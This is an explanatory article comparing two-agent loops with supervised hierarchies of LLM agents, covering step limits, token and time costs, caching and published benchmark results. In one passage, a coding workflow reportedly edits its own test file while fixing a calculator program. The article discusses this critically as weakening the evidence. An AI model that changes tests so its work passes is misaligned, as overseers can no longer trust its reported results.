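# Hierarchical orchestration of LLM agents: when deeper search pays off and when step limits and runtime costs dominate

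## Two-agent loops and supervised teams of language-model agents

Developers build larger systems from a language model, a program that continues text, by calling it many times and using its answers to decide what to do next. Orchestration is the way work passes between the model's roles in such a system, such as writer and reviewer. In a two-agent loop, a generator writes an output and a critic reviews it, and they alternate until a stopping rule or a cap ends the run. In a supervised team, also called a hierarchy, a supervisor agent decides which worker acts next and when the run ends. The team can divide a subject further and search in more directions, but it also makes more calls, takes longer and has more chances to hit a limit before it finishes. The choice between the designs therefore depends on whether the extra search outweighs these drawbacks.

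### Agents, calls and histories

A call is one request to a model, which takes in text and returns text. Models read and write in tokens, each roughly a word or three to four characters by the rule of thumb in *Context Windows Aren't Memory*. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, including the history so far and the new output. According to Anthropic, it holds up to one million tokens, depending on the model.

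Calls to Anthropic's Claude models are stateless by default, so a program continuing a conversation resends the whole conversation with each request. An agent's memory is therefore text that a program stores and resends, and the designer chooses what goes into it.

An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly and whose outputs determine what happens next. The program gives the model instructions, a history and often tools, which are functions the program can run when the model calls them, such as a web search. The generator and the critic may well be the same model, but they count as two agents because they get different standing instructions and often different histories.

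Agents can share a history by reading from and writing to one record, as they do in LangGraph, a software library for building agents. LangChain's *Graph API* describes a shared state, nodes that read the state and return updates to it, and edges that determine which node runs next. A new value overwrites the old one unless the developer arranges for the two to be combined, so a list of messages grows only if the developer sets it up that way.

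### One task through both designs

Engineers use a failure modes and effects analysis to set out how a system, such as a water pump, can fail and what follows from each failure. *Chat-of-Thought* (2025) describes a multi-agent system that drafts these analyses for industry, on the grounds that writing them by hand is laborious and needs expertise from several disciplines.

In a two-agent loop, the generator might start a list of pump failures with five entries: the shaft seal leaks, the bearings seize, the impeller wears, the motor burns out, and the pump delivers no water. The critic flags "delivers no water" as a consequence of other failures rather than a separate one. It also notes that cavitation is missing (vapour bubbles form at low pressure and pit the impeller when they collapse). The generator revises the list, the critic finds no further problems, and the run ends. This takes four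 calls and two rounds, where a round is one pass of generating and reviewing.

A supervised team with the same two workers needs nine calls to cover the same ground.

| Call | Two-agent loop | Supervised team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generator drafts five failures | Supervisor reads the task, picks the generator |
| 2 | Critic rejects one, names a missing one | Generator drafts five failures |
| 3 | Generator revises | Supervisor reads the draft, picks the critic |
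| 4 | Critic approves; the run ends | Critic rejects one, names a missing one |
| 5 | | Supervisor sends the objections to the generator |
| 6 | | Generator revises |
| 7 | | Supervisor picks the critic again |
| 8 | | Critic approves |
| 9 | | Supervisor ends the run |

The supervisor accounts for all five extra calls. They bring no benefit here, because the supervisor always chooses the step the loop would have taken anyway. They could help if it chose differently. For example, it might bring in another generator for the electrical parts alone after call 4, or after call 6 it might skip the second review because the change was small.

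This back-and-forth is typical of supervised designs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a patient-monitoring example in LangGraph. Its main path goes from a monitor to an advisor, a safety check and a caregiver node, and the supervisor runs between each node and the next, taking up three of the seven steps.

In a two-agent loop, an ordinary program runs the steps in a fixed order, whereas in a supervised team a model decides the next step. The model can choose badly, so designers often restrict its choices. *DynaMate2* (2026), a supervised system for scientific workflows, gives its supervisor a hint about which specialist to use and leaves the choice open only when the hint is missing or ambiguous. It also requires a specialist to call at least one of its tools before handing back control.

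Moving from the loop to the team also changes which agent can end the run. In the pump loop, the critic decides, subject to a cap on rounds. In the team, the critic only reports, and the supervisor may stop early or carry on regardless. Some loops instead stop when the output passes a verifier, a check outside the model's own judgement such as a test suite or a schema validator. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) treats this as a separate pattern. Its "generator-critic" stops on a judgement of quality, while its "self-heal loop" stops on a passed check. A verifier can check little in the pump list, because a schema validator can confirm that every entry names a part and a cause but cannot detect that cavitation is missing.

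What each agent reads matters at least as much as how the agents are connected, though it is harder to see in a diagram. In a simple loop, both agents can read the whole exchange. In a team, the supervisor often writes the worker's brief, and the worker has only the information in that brief. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context and a task message, while a "fork" inherits the entire conversation. A fresh context is shorter and keeps out clutter, but if the supervisor leaves out that the pump runs submerged, the generator will list failures for a pump that isn't submerged.

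A worker in a supervised team may also supervise other agents. For example, a worker responsible for the motor could assign the windings to one agent and the bearings to another. Huang and Zhou use "hierarchy" only for this kind of nested delegation and call a single coordinator with its workers "orchestrate". Both are supervised teams, but they differ in depth, which is the number of levels of delegation below the top agent.

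### A supervisor with nobody to choose between

A system's name is a poor guide to its design. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) built what they call a supervisor-coder agent, a two-agent loop for analyzing Higgs boson decays into two photons. Snakemake, a conventional workflow manager, runs the five stages of the analysis in a fixed order, so no model chooses the sequence. Within a stage, the supervisor turns the physicist's request into instructions, the coder writes a Python script from them, and an execution engine runs the script. If the script crashes, the supervisor receives the error message, its original instruction and the code, and writes new instructions. Because there is only one worker, the supervisor does no routing and acts as a critic that also writes the coder's instructions.

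Gendreau-Distler and colleagues describe a limit of three corrections per stage, after which the trial counts as unsuccessful; an earlier configuration allowed five. The actual limit appears to be slightly tighter, at three scripts per stage including the first draft, because they report a maximum of seven calls (one initial supervisor call and three supervisor-coder cycles) and their log labels the coder's first script as attempt one of three.

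The same log, from the stage that sorts collision events into categories, records a run of three calls. The supervisor received the user's 1,418-token prompt. The coder received only the supervisor's 810-token version of the task, so it could not notice anything the supervisor had misunderstood in the prompt. The script ran without an error, and the supervisor read 2,832 tokens of feedback and ended the run with a ten-token reply saying it was satisfied.

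### A team with a team inside it

*Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically* (Wang, Moriyama and colleagues, 2025) describes TalkHier, a supervised team in the full sense, developed at Sony. Its main supervisor oversees three members: a generator, a revisor and an evaluation supervisor. The evaluation supervisor is a worker in the main team and also heads its own team of evaluators. Separate agents write and revise, whereas one agent did both in the pump example.

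Each evaluator judges by a single criterion. Questions about moral scenarios have four evaluators, covering intent, normality, responsibility and well-being. College physics questions have two, one for the mathematics and one for the physical principles. A version for pumps might use one evaluator to check that every component appears and another to check that each entry is a failure rather than a symptom.

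A round begins when the main supervisor passes the current answer to the evaluation supervisor, which assigns each evaluator a criterion. The evaluation supervisor condenses the evaluators' reports into one summary, and the main supervisor compares that summary with a quality threshold. If the answer passes, the run ends. If not, the revisor rewrites it and another round starts. The threshold is a phrase such as "ensuring correctness" rather than a number, so in practice the main supervisor decides whether an answer is good enough. The number of rounds is also limited, and in Wang and colleagues' printed algorithm, a run that reaches the limit returns the latest revision without evaluating it.

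The supervisor's prompt allows more flexibility than this sequence suggests. The model must analyse the latest message, either name the team member who should act next or answer FINISH, and supply instructions, background and any intermediate output for the next member. Each agent keeps its own memory instead of reading a state shared by all agents, so the supervisor's message has to include whatever a member needs to know about the problem.

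### Rounds, depth and steps

A round is one pass of generating and reviewing. Depth is the number of levels of delegation, which is one in the supervised pump team and two in TalkHier. Running a generator and a critic for fifty rounds does not add depth. A step is a unit of execution that a framework counts towards its limit. In LangGraph, this unit is a super-step. Nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, while nodes that run in sequence each use their own. With one node per agent, the pump loop took four steps and the pump team took nine.

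The term "recursion limit" makes these counts easy to confuse. In agent frameworks it usually caps steps, although a newcomer would expect it to cap nesting, because recursion in programming means that a procedure calls itself. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* illustrates the error raised at the limit with two nodes that pass control to each other forever, a design with no nesting. *DynaMate2* states its recursion limit in "hops", 25 by default. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found only one agent, Cline, whose main loop is truly recursive. A graph-based agent in the same survey uses recursion limits of 30 and 150 to guarantee that its loops stop. Theoretical work still uses the stricter meaning. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), recursion depth counts nested calls, not iterations within a run.

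Products that limit depth tend to have a separate setting for it. Claude Code by default lets subagents start other subagents down to three layers below the main conversation, and a different setting limits the turns a subagent may take. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the main session in Codex, the company's coding agent, counts as level zero and the default maximum is one, so the main agent can start workers but those workers cannot start others. A developer who responds to a recursion error by removing a level of the hierarchy may be fixing the wrong problem, because two agents that never agree will hit the same limit.

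### What the designer trades off

Granularity is how finely an output divides its subject. In a list of pump failures, "seal failure" is a coarse entry, while "seal faces worn by dry running" and "seal ring hardened by heat" are finer ones. Measuring granularity requires both the number of distinct valid items and their level of detail. Counting lines is not enough, since an agent can lengthen a list by rewording an entry or inventing one. A finer list is also not always more useful, because a maintenance planner may find twelve failures easier to act on than two hundred.

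The longest chain of calls that must wait for one another determines wall-clock time, the time from the start of a run to its result. In the pump examples, every call waits for the previous one, so all five of the team's supervisor calls add to the delay. Evaluators that judge the same answer by different criteria can run at the same time, in which case only the slowest adds to the delay. Executing code can also take longer than the model calls, as in the logged physics run, where the coder's script took 71 of the 99 seconds.

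The bill for a run depends on how many tokens its calls read and write. Because each call resends its history, an early draft of the pump list is counted again in every later call that includes it. The three calls of the physics run read 5,060 tokens and wrote 1,920. OpenAI warns that subagent workflows use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs because each subagent does its own model and tool work. Many systems therefore set a token cap, which limits how many tokens one call or a whole run may use.

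Completion rate here means the share of runs that end by their own stopping rule rather than because of a limit or an error. Each added hand-off brings a run closer to its limit and adds a call that can fail. Systems differ in how clearly they report an interrupted run. LangGraph raises an error at its recursion limit, and Claude Code marks the output of a subagent that ran out of turns as partial, but TalkHier's algorithm returns its last revision in the same form as an approved answer. A completed run can still be wrong. In the physics run above, the supervisor accepted the work and the run ended properly, but a separate validation failed it because the script had produced five category boundaries where the reference solution had four. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues use "completion rate" for the share of trials that succeed, so completion rates from different papers may not measure the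 same thing.

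## Estimating the calls, tokens and time of a run

A designer can estimate what a run will cost before building it. The estimate needs the sequence of calls, the amount of text each call reads and writes, and the model's speed and prices. One trial call per role is usually enough to get the text lengths roughly right. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the calls of a typical run in order, and then those of a run that continues until it reaches its cap.
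2. Next to each call, write how many tokens it reads, including history and tool results, and how many it writes.
3. Add up the two columns separately, because providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.
4. Find the longest chain of calls that have to wait for one another, and add up the time for that chain alone, including any tools it runs.

The run that reaches its cap needs its own estimate because cost can rise much faster than the number of rounds.

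### Rereading the history

Suppose every call reads a prompt of p tokens plus everything the agents have written so far, and then writes l tokens itself. The first call reads p tokens, the second reads p + l, and call number k reads p + (k − 1)l. Over N calls, later calls reread the first output N − 1 times, the second N − 2 times, and so on down to the last output, which no call rereads. Adding the Nl tokens of writing gives:

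total tokens = Np + lN(N − 1)/2 + Nl

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also calculates the input of a single call as the starting prompt plus all earlier outputs the system keeps. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) derives the squared growth for tool results, which count as outputs once they enter the history. The growth matters at ordinary run lengths. According to *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software engineering agents, a highly autonomous pipeline can make five to thirty calls for one task and resend the accumulated history each time.

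For the pump list, the instructions and pump data might take 2,000 tokens and each draft or review 1,000. Five rounds of the two-agent loop take ten calls, with 65,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, or 75,000 in total. Ten rounds would use 250,000, more than three times as many.

The next design adds a supervisor that writes 200 tokens before each worker call and once more to end the run. All three agents share one history. For W worker calls and supervisor messages of s tokens, the team reads (2W + 1)p + (l + s)W² + Ws tokens and writes Wl + (W + 1)s. The table compares the designs for the same ten worker outputs. The times are based on an assumed output speed of 50 tokens a second, plus 2 seconds per call.

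| | Two-agent loop | Supervised team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10 | 21 |
| Tokens read | 65,000 | 164,000 |
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 12,200 |
| Total tokens | 75,000 | 176,200 |
| Time | 220 seconds | 286 seconds |

The supervisor writes 2,200 tokens but reads 88,000 over its eleven calls. The workers also read 11,000 more than before, because the history now includes the supervisor's messages. The team uses about 2.3 times as many tokens as the loop, and the ratio stays between 2.3 and 2.4 for longer runs. With the team's 176,200 tokens, the loop could run eight rounds instead of five, so an eight-round loop is the fairer comparison.

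### Why time grows more slowly than tokens

The team takes only 30% longer than the loop despite using more than twice the tokens. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases of a call that account for this. The model first processes the whole input (prefill), then produces the output one token at a time (decoding). Each input token therefore takes much less time than each output token. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's older GPT-4o took 4.3 seconds to begin answering a 50,000-token prompt. Producing 50,000 tokens at 50 a second would take almost 17 minutes.

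A supervisor that reads a lot and writes little therefore adds many tokens but little time, unless it reasons at length before it answers. *The Reasoning Tax* notes that reasoning hidden by the provider adds to the cost and delay of a call without necessarily lengthening the history passed to later calls. If each of the eleven supervisor calls produced 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before its 200-token message, the run would take 506 seconds instead of 286. An estimate should count those tokens as writing even though no other agent sees them.

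The assumed speed also needs checking against a real run. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues logged a physics run with three calls and 1,920 written tokens. The formula predicts 44 seconds for those calls, but they took at most 28, so the model was faster than the assumed 50 tokens a second. The coder's script took longer than all three calls together.

InfoQ's *The Self-Building Agent* reports a much larger gap between designs than 30%. It compares two versions of a coding system that a code assistant built with LangChain4j, a Java library for building agents. In the first version, a supervisor directed four agents that explored the code, planned, edited and ran tests. The second was a fixed workflow with the same four activities, plus a review loop around the planning, an evaluation loop around the test runs and a final summary. Both versions had to repair a small calculator program with four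 faulty methods. The supervised version took more than six minutes and the fixed workflow took two, even though the workflow had more agents. The article attributes the difference to the supervisor, which had to generate each call and its arguments.

The factor of three comes from one session of each design on one easy task, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. The supervised version reported changing only the calculator, while the workflow reported also updating the test file. A run that edits its own tests has an easier job, so passing all eleven tests means less. The choice of model also mattered. With GPT-4o, the supervised version got stuck calling tools and stopped with an error after more than 100 calls in a row, and it finished only with the newer GPT-5 mini. An estimate based only on successful runs would leave out the calls, tokens and time used by failed runs like that one.

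### Trees of agents

So far, each call has waited for the one before it, but a supervisor can also split a task among workers that run at the same time. Suppose each supervisor has three branches below it and makes two calls, one to plan the split and one to merge the results. At depth 1, the branches are three workers. At depth 2, they are three more supervisors with three workers each. In general, a tree with b branches per supervisor and depth d has b^d workers and (b^d − 1)/(b − 1) supervisors. With three branches and one call per worker, the total is 2 × 3^d − 1 calls, but the longest chain of sequential calls is only 2d + 1, because the branches run in parallel.

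The next table adds tokens and times. It assumes that every call starts with its own 2,000-token prompt, which includes its brief, instead of a shared history. It also assumes that a plan is 200 tokens and that a worker's result and a merged result are 1,000 tokens each. A merging supervisor's input also includes the three results it merges.

| Depth | Calls | Calls in longest chain | Total tokens | Time, siblings in parallel | Time, one call at a time |
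|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 17,200 | 50 s | 94 s |
| 2 | 17 | 5 | 59,800 | 78 s | 310 s |
| 3 | 53 | 7 | 187,600 | 106 s | 958 s |

Each extra level roughly triples the calls and tokens but adds only 28 seconds. The 53 calls at depth 3 use about as many tokens as the 21 calls of the earlier team, because no agent rereads a long history. Producing the same 27 worker outputs one after another in a single shared history would take 432,000 tokens. However, each worker starts with a fresh context that lacks the other workers' findings, so it may repeat their work.

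These times also depend on the merged reports being short. At depth 3, the top supervisor's 1,000-token report condenses 27,000 tokens of worker output, so most of the detail is lost. If every merge kept all of it, the last one would write 27,000 tokens and take nine minutes, and the whole run would take almost fourteen minutes. A designer who wants the full list of pump failures should have an ordinary program join the workers' lists and use the model only to find duplicates.

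Three things commonly prevent siblings from running in parallel. One is a provider's rate limit, which caps requests or tokens per minute. If a limit lets only nine of the 27 workers run at once, they need three waves instead of one, which adds 44 seconds. Caching doesn't help with OpenAI's tokens-per-minute limits, because cached tokens still count towards them.

Dependencies between the parts can also lengthen a run. If the worker on the pump's motor needs to know which seal failures let water in, it has to wait for the worker on the seals, and the longest chain of calls grows by one. If a planning agent misses this dependency, the workers run in parallel but the motor worker's list is incomplete.

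The supervisor also has to wait for its slowest worker. If one call in twenty stalls, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three workers stalls is 14%. With 27 workers, at depth 3, it is 75%. An estimate for a wide tree should therefore use the time of a slow call, unless the supervisor merges at a deadline without waiting for the last result.

### From tokens to money

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, the mid-priced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both currently have list prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list. At those rates, the ten-call loop in the first example costs $0.23 and the supervised team costs $0.45. Prices change quickly. For example, Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for its top model, Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to Anthropic's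 *Claude Fable 5.2*. Cost comparisons between designs stay valid longer than the dollar amounts, provided that the prices for reading, writing and caching change in proportion.

Prompt caching and cheaper supervisors can both reduce the cost, and the next table applies them to the same two runs. The cheap supervisor uses Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, which both cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, a twentieth of the workers' rates.

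| | Two-agent loop | Team, one model throughout | Team, cheap supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.23 | $0.45 | $0.26 |
| Caching, each role's instructions first | $0.16 | $0.23 | $0.17 |
| Caching, shared history first | $0.13 | $0.17 | $0.14 |

### Prompt caching

A prompt cache stores a model's intermediate results for the beginning of a request. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and charges less for that part. Storing text for the shortest available lifetime (five minutes at Anthropic, 30 minutes for OpenAI's recent models) costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs 0.05 times the input price on the two mid-priced models above and 0.1 times on many others. OpenAI's recent models cache a prefix only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long.

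Caching helps agents that resend a growing history, because most of each request repeats an earlier one. It also narrows the cost gap between the designs, because once repeated input is nearly free, output tokens make up most of the cost, and the supervisor generates few of them. In the bottom row of the table, the team costs 29% more than the loop, close to the 30% difference in time.

The two caching rows differ because a request can reuse cached text only if it matches exactly from the first token. A timestamp at the top of the prompt therefore prevents reuse on every call. If the generator's and critic's requests open with different instructions, neither can reuse the other's cache, and the developer pays to store the same history once per role. Putting the shared task and history first and the role's instructions last avoids this duplication. The agents must also have the same tool definitions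 in the same order, since those come before the conversation. OpenAI lets developers keep a common list and restrict which tools each call may use.

Lumer and colleagues measured the savings from caching in a web research agent with a 10,000-token system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each request. They ran 40 sessions per setting on each of four models. The best caching setting for each model cut cost by 41% to 80% and the time to the first token by 6% to 31%. In the worked example, caching with the shared history first saves 42% for the loop and 62% for the team, within the measured range for cost. Cutting 31% from each two-second wait for the first token would save only about six of the loop's 220 seconds.

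On three of the four models, caching only the system prompt saved slightly more than caching everything. It saved slightly less on GPT-4o, where caching everything delayed the first token by 8.8%. These results depend on the system prompt being long. In the pump loop, caching only the 2,000-token prompt would cut the cost from $0.23 to about $0.20, while caching the history as well cuts it to $0.13. OpenAI also advises that in long conversations, caching the history can save more than caching the instructions.

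A cache hit is never certain, so the estimate should include a figure without caching. Cache entries can expire while a person reviews a draft or a tool runs for a long time. Parallel siblings that start together may also miss the cache because no earlier request has stored the entry they need, although OpenAI lets developers prepare the cache beforehand. According to an account quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Claude Code's developers run alerts on the cache hit rate and treat a low rate as an incident.

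### Shorter histories

An older way to cut costs is to send less text. The generator may need only the current draft and the latest review, and the critic only the draft. Trimming the input this way reduces the ten-call loop from 75,000 tokens to 43,000. Without caching, the trimmed loop costs about $0.17, which is more than the full history costs with good caching. Caching the fixed prompt as well brings the cost down to $0.14. But the critic can no longer see which objections the agents have already settled, so it may raise them again and add a round.

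Shortening tool results often saves more tokens than shortening agents' messages, because tool results can be much longer than anything an agent writes. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) models a client that keeps large results out of the conversation and gives the agent a short digest instead. Over 1,465 production tool calls, this lowered the average from 14,319 tokens per call to 2,909, including the parts that agents went back to read. If an agent makes eight calls in one conversation and rereads all earlier results at each call, the rereading would take about 401,000 tokens with full results and 81,000 with digests.

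Having a model summarise the history saves less money when the cache works well. Anthropic's *prompt caching* explains that Claude Code sends the whole conversation in an extra request to produce the summary, then has to build a new cache for the shortened conversation. Suppose the pump loop's history has reached 12,000 tokens, including the prompt, and a summary reduces it to 3,000. Without caching, the summary costs about 3.4 cents and pays for itself after two more calls. With caching, it costs about 1.4 cents but saves less than a tenth of a cent per later call, so it takes about fifteen calls to pay for itself. A designer might still summarise earlier to stay within the context window or remove distracting material. Summarising is cheapest before the cache expires, because after that the old history is charged at full price.

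Agents can also exchange internal vectors, the numbers a model computes before choosing a word, instead of text. In *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026) connected small open models so that each passes its vectors to the next through a small network trained to translate between them. In their main tests, a planner, a critic and a solver went through one to three rounds, and only the solver wrote text, at the end. The comparison system had the same structure, but its agents exchanged text.

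| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up over text | 1.2 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| Average reduction in tokens | 34.6% | 65.5% | 75.6% |

The advantage grows with each round because the text system has to write more. On a set of maths problems with the smallest models, the text system's token count rose from 1,185 in one round to 3,059 in three, while the vector system's stayed near 500. Over the same rounds, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 69.1% with text and rose from 75.8% to 77.8% with vectors. Zou and colleagues used models of under ten billion parameters and trained the connecting networks for them. A developer who calls a commercial model through its provider's interface usually can't access its internal vectors, so this method is for teams that run their own models.

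### Cheaper models for routing

A supervisor that only picks the next worker can often run on a small model. Anthropic lists routing among the intended uses of Haiku 5.5. In the uncached example, switching to a small model lowers the supervisor's cost from about 20 cents to 1 cent, and the team then costs only 3 cents more than the loop. A wrong choice near the end of the run wastes a worker call that costs about 3 cents and takes 22 seconds. Five or six such mistakes would cancel the savings, though the lost time might matter sooner.

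In experiments with multi-agent workflows, *Total Cost of Agency* (2026) found that total cost depended mainly on which model ran each step, more than on how the system managed its memory. It reports that large models cost 20 to 25 times as much per token as small ones. The current gap can be wider, since Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much as Haiku 5.5, and Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much. Switching models within a conversation adds to the cost because each model has its own cache, so the new model must read the entire history at the uncached rate. Keeping the supervisor on one model for the whole run avoids this extra cost.

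The opposite arrangement, a large planner with small workers, can also save money. In *Agentic Discovery of Non-Canonical Antimicrobial Peptides with AMPGAN v3*, Jung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in a search for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that could kill bacteria. A large Gemini model planned the work, and agents on a much smaller one generated, filtered and checked candidates. They compared this team with two versions of a single large-model agent, one that could make several tool calls at once and one limited to one call at a time. They ran each setting ten times at three task sizes. At every size, the team made fewer tool calls than the agent that could make several at once. For 20 candidates, the reduction came from the checking stage.

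Runs with fewer tool calls did not always produce less text. For 20 candidates, the team wrote about 16,300 tokens per run, against 9,900 for the batching agent and 24,800 for the one-at-a-time agent. The planner wrote only 3,700 of the team's tokens, so the team's writing is cheaper than the batching agent's whenever the small model costs less than about half as much per token. At a twentieth of the price, the team's writing would cost 56% less. These figures exclude reading, which accounts for more than half of the cost in the pump example without caching. The team also differed from the single agents in its models and in how it divided the tools, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the structure. All runs returned the requested number of candidates, but this is weak evidence that the candidates were equally good.

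### Paying for speed or accepting delay

Providers also sell faster generation. Anthropic's fast mode generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. At that speed, the loop in the example would take 100 seconds instead of 220, and the team 140 instead of 286. The team would then take 40% longer than the loop, up from 30%, because it makes more calls and each call still adds two seconds.

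Discounts for delayed processing suit designs that make many calls in parallel better than those that make them in sequence. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that it can process later, and OpenAI takes 30% off some models for background requests with a two-hour completion window. In a ten-call loop, each request has to wait for the previous answer, so with two-hour windows a run could take up to twenty hours. A company with fifty pumps to analyse could still use the discount by running fifty loops in parallel and sending one call from each loop in every batch.

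## Which tasks gain from a supervisor and several workers

A supervised team costs more to run than a single agent or a simple loop, so it needs better results to be worth building. Published comparisons disagree widely about whether it gets them. In one study, the same team design raised the success rate on financial questions by 81% and halved it on a crafting game. Much of the disagreement comes down to the task, and a designer can check a task before writing any supervisor code:

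1. Split the task into parts on paper, and mark every part that needs another part's result. Workers help most with parts they can finish without waiting for each other.
2. Run one agent on a sample of real examples. If it already succeeds on most of them, a team has little left to gain and can still do harm.
3. Count the tools the task needs, and see whether each worker could manage with only a few of them.

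Of the task features that might favor using a supervisor and several workers, independence between the parts has the strongest evidence and the number of tools has the weakest. Listing pump failures splits into fairly independent parts, because seals, bearings and motors fail mostly for separate reasons. Rewording one entry in that list is a poor fit because there is nothing to divide among workers.

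### Five designs on six benchmarks

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a supervisor, called the orchestrator, that assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the workers debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some messages between workers. The study covered 260 configurations across six benchmarks, with one model missing from the last two because its provider had withdrawn it.

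| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent succeeds | Centralised team succeeds | Relative change, centralised | Range over the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 5 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 3 | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | −35% to +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | −11% to +5.6% |
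| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 7 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The mean change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but without the finance benchmark it would be about −15%. Relative changes also make the finance gain look larger than the PlanCraft loss, although the centralised team gained 28 percentage points on finance and lost 29 on PlanCraft. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are weak evidence, because each configuration ran only 20 tasks there.

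### Why the crafting team failed and the finance team succeeded

Kim and colleagues examined records of individual runs to explain the contrast. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting worker did anything necessary. The team spent much of its effort on messages about a job with three short steps, each depending on the one before.

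A question about a merger is easier to divide among workers. The single agent searched the news, looked briefly at company filings, and then spent five turns following leads one at a time, but its research was still too narrow. In the centralised team, one worker read the regulatory news, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' findings before the orchestrator combined them at the end.

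The researchers chose these examples, but they fit the size of the differences. Kim and colleagues add that the two benchmarks have almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), and conclude that dependence between steps matters more than difficulty. That argument is weaker than it looks, because they set the scores partly by how much using a team had hurt performance on each benchmark, so the scores aren't an independent measure of the tasks.

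### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They conclude from it that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks.

The pattern is clearest in their SWE-bench results, where the centralised team did better than the single agent for all three models that scored below 45% alone, and worse for all six that scored above it. GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. Some of this is probably chance, since a model that was lucky in its single-agent run will tend to score lower in any second run of only 20 tasks.

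The 45% threshold is a better reason to skip a team than to build one. Single agents averaged below 45% on three of the six benchmarks, but the centralised team clearly helped on only the financial one. It made no difference on web search and did worse on command-line tasks.

The exact figure also has weak statistical support. It comes from dividing one coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, which puts the threshold 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score. The first coefficient has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying it across that range moves the threshold from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above. The second coefficient measures how fast the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent improves. It is significant (p = 0.004) if the 260 configurations are treated as independent, but they share just six benchmarks, and a test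 that allows for this gives p = 0.105.

Kim and colleagues still describe the shrinking benefit as confirmed under the stricter test, but the coefficient that passes is the one for the single-agent score itself. It shows only that teams, unsurprisingly, also tend to succeed where single agents do.

The full equation has a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. For three newer models, however, it always predicted the hybrid team, which was never the best design.

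### Overhead, errors and tools

All the designs in the study had the same tools and task prompts, but it is hard to tell how much computation each received. Kim and colleagues write in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched total tokens, at an average of 4,800 per run. Their listed settings don't fit either description easily. The single agent could take up to ten iterations, while the centralised team's three workers could each take three per round for up to five rounds, or 45 in total, not counting the orchestrator's.

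The single agent and the centralised team succeeded almost equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but the team had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. The finance gain may therefore come partly from extra computation, and the PlanCraft loss is more striking because the extra computation didn't prevent it. If the budgets really were equal, each worker had few tokens to use, and a team with a larger budget might do better. Separating these explanations requires a comparison at known, equal budgets.

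The often-quoted 285% overhead for centralised teams is the increase in turns per run, from 7.2 to 27.7, not an estimate of money or time. The overhead was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams.

Kim and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, which used fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent doing the same research would also use far more tokens than a chat, so using several agents instead of one multiplies token use by much less than fifteen.

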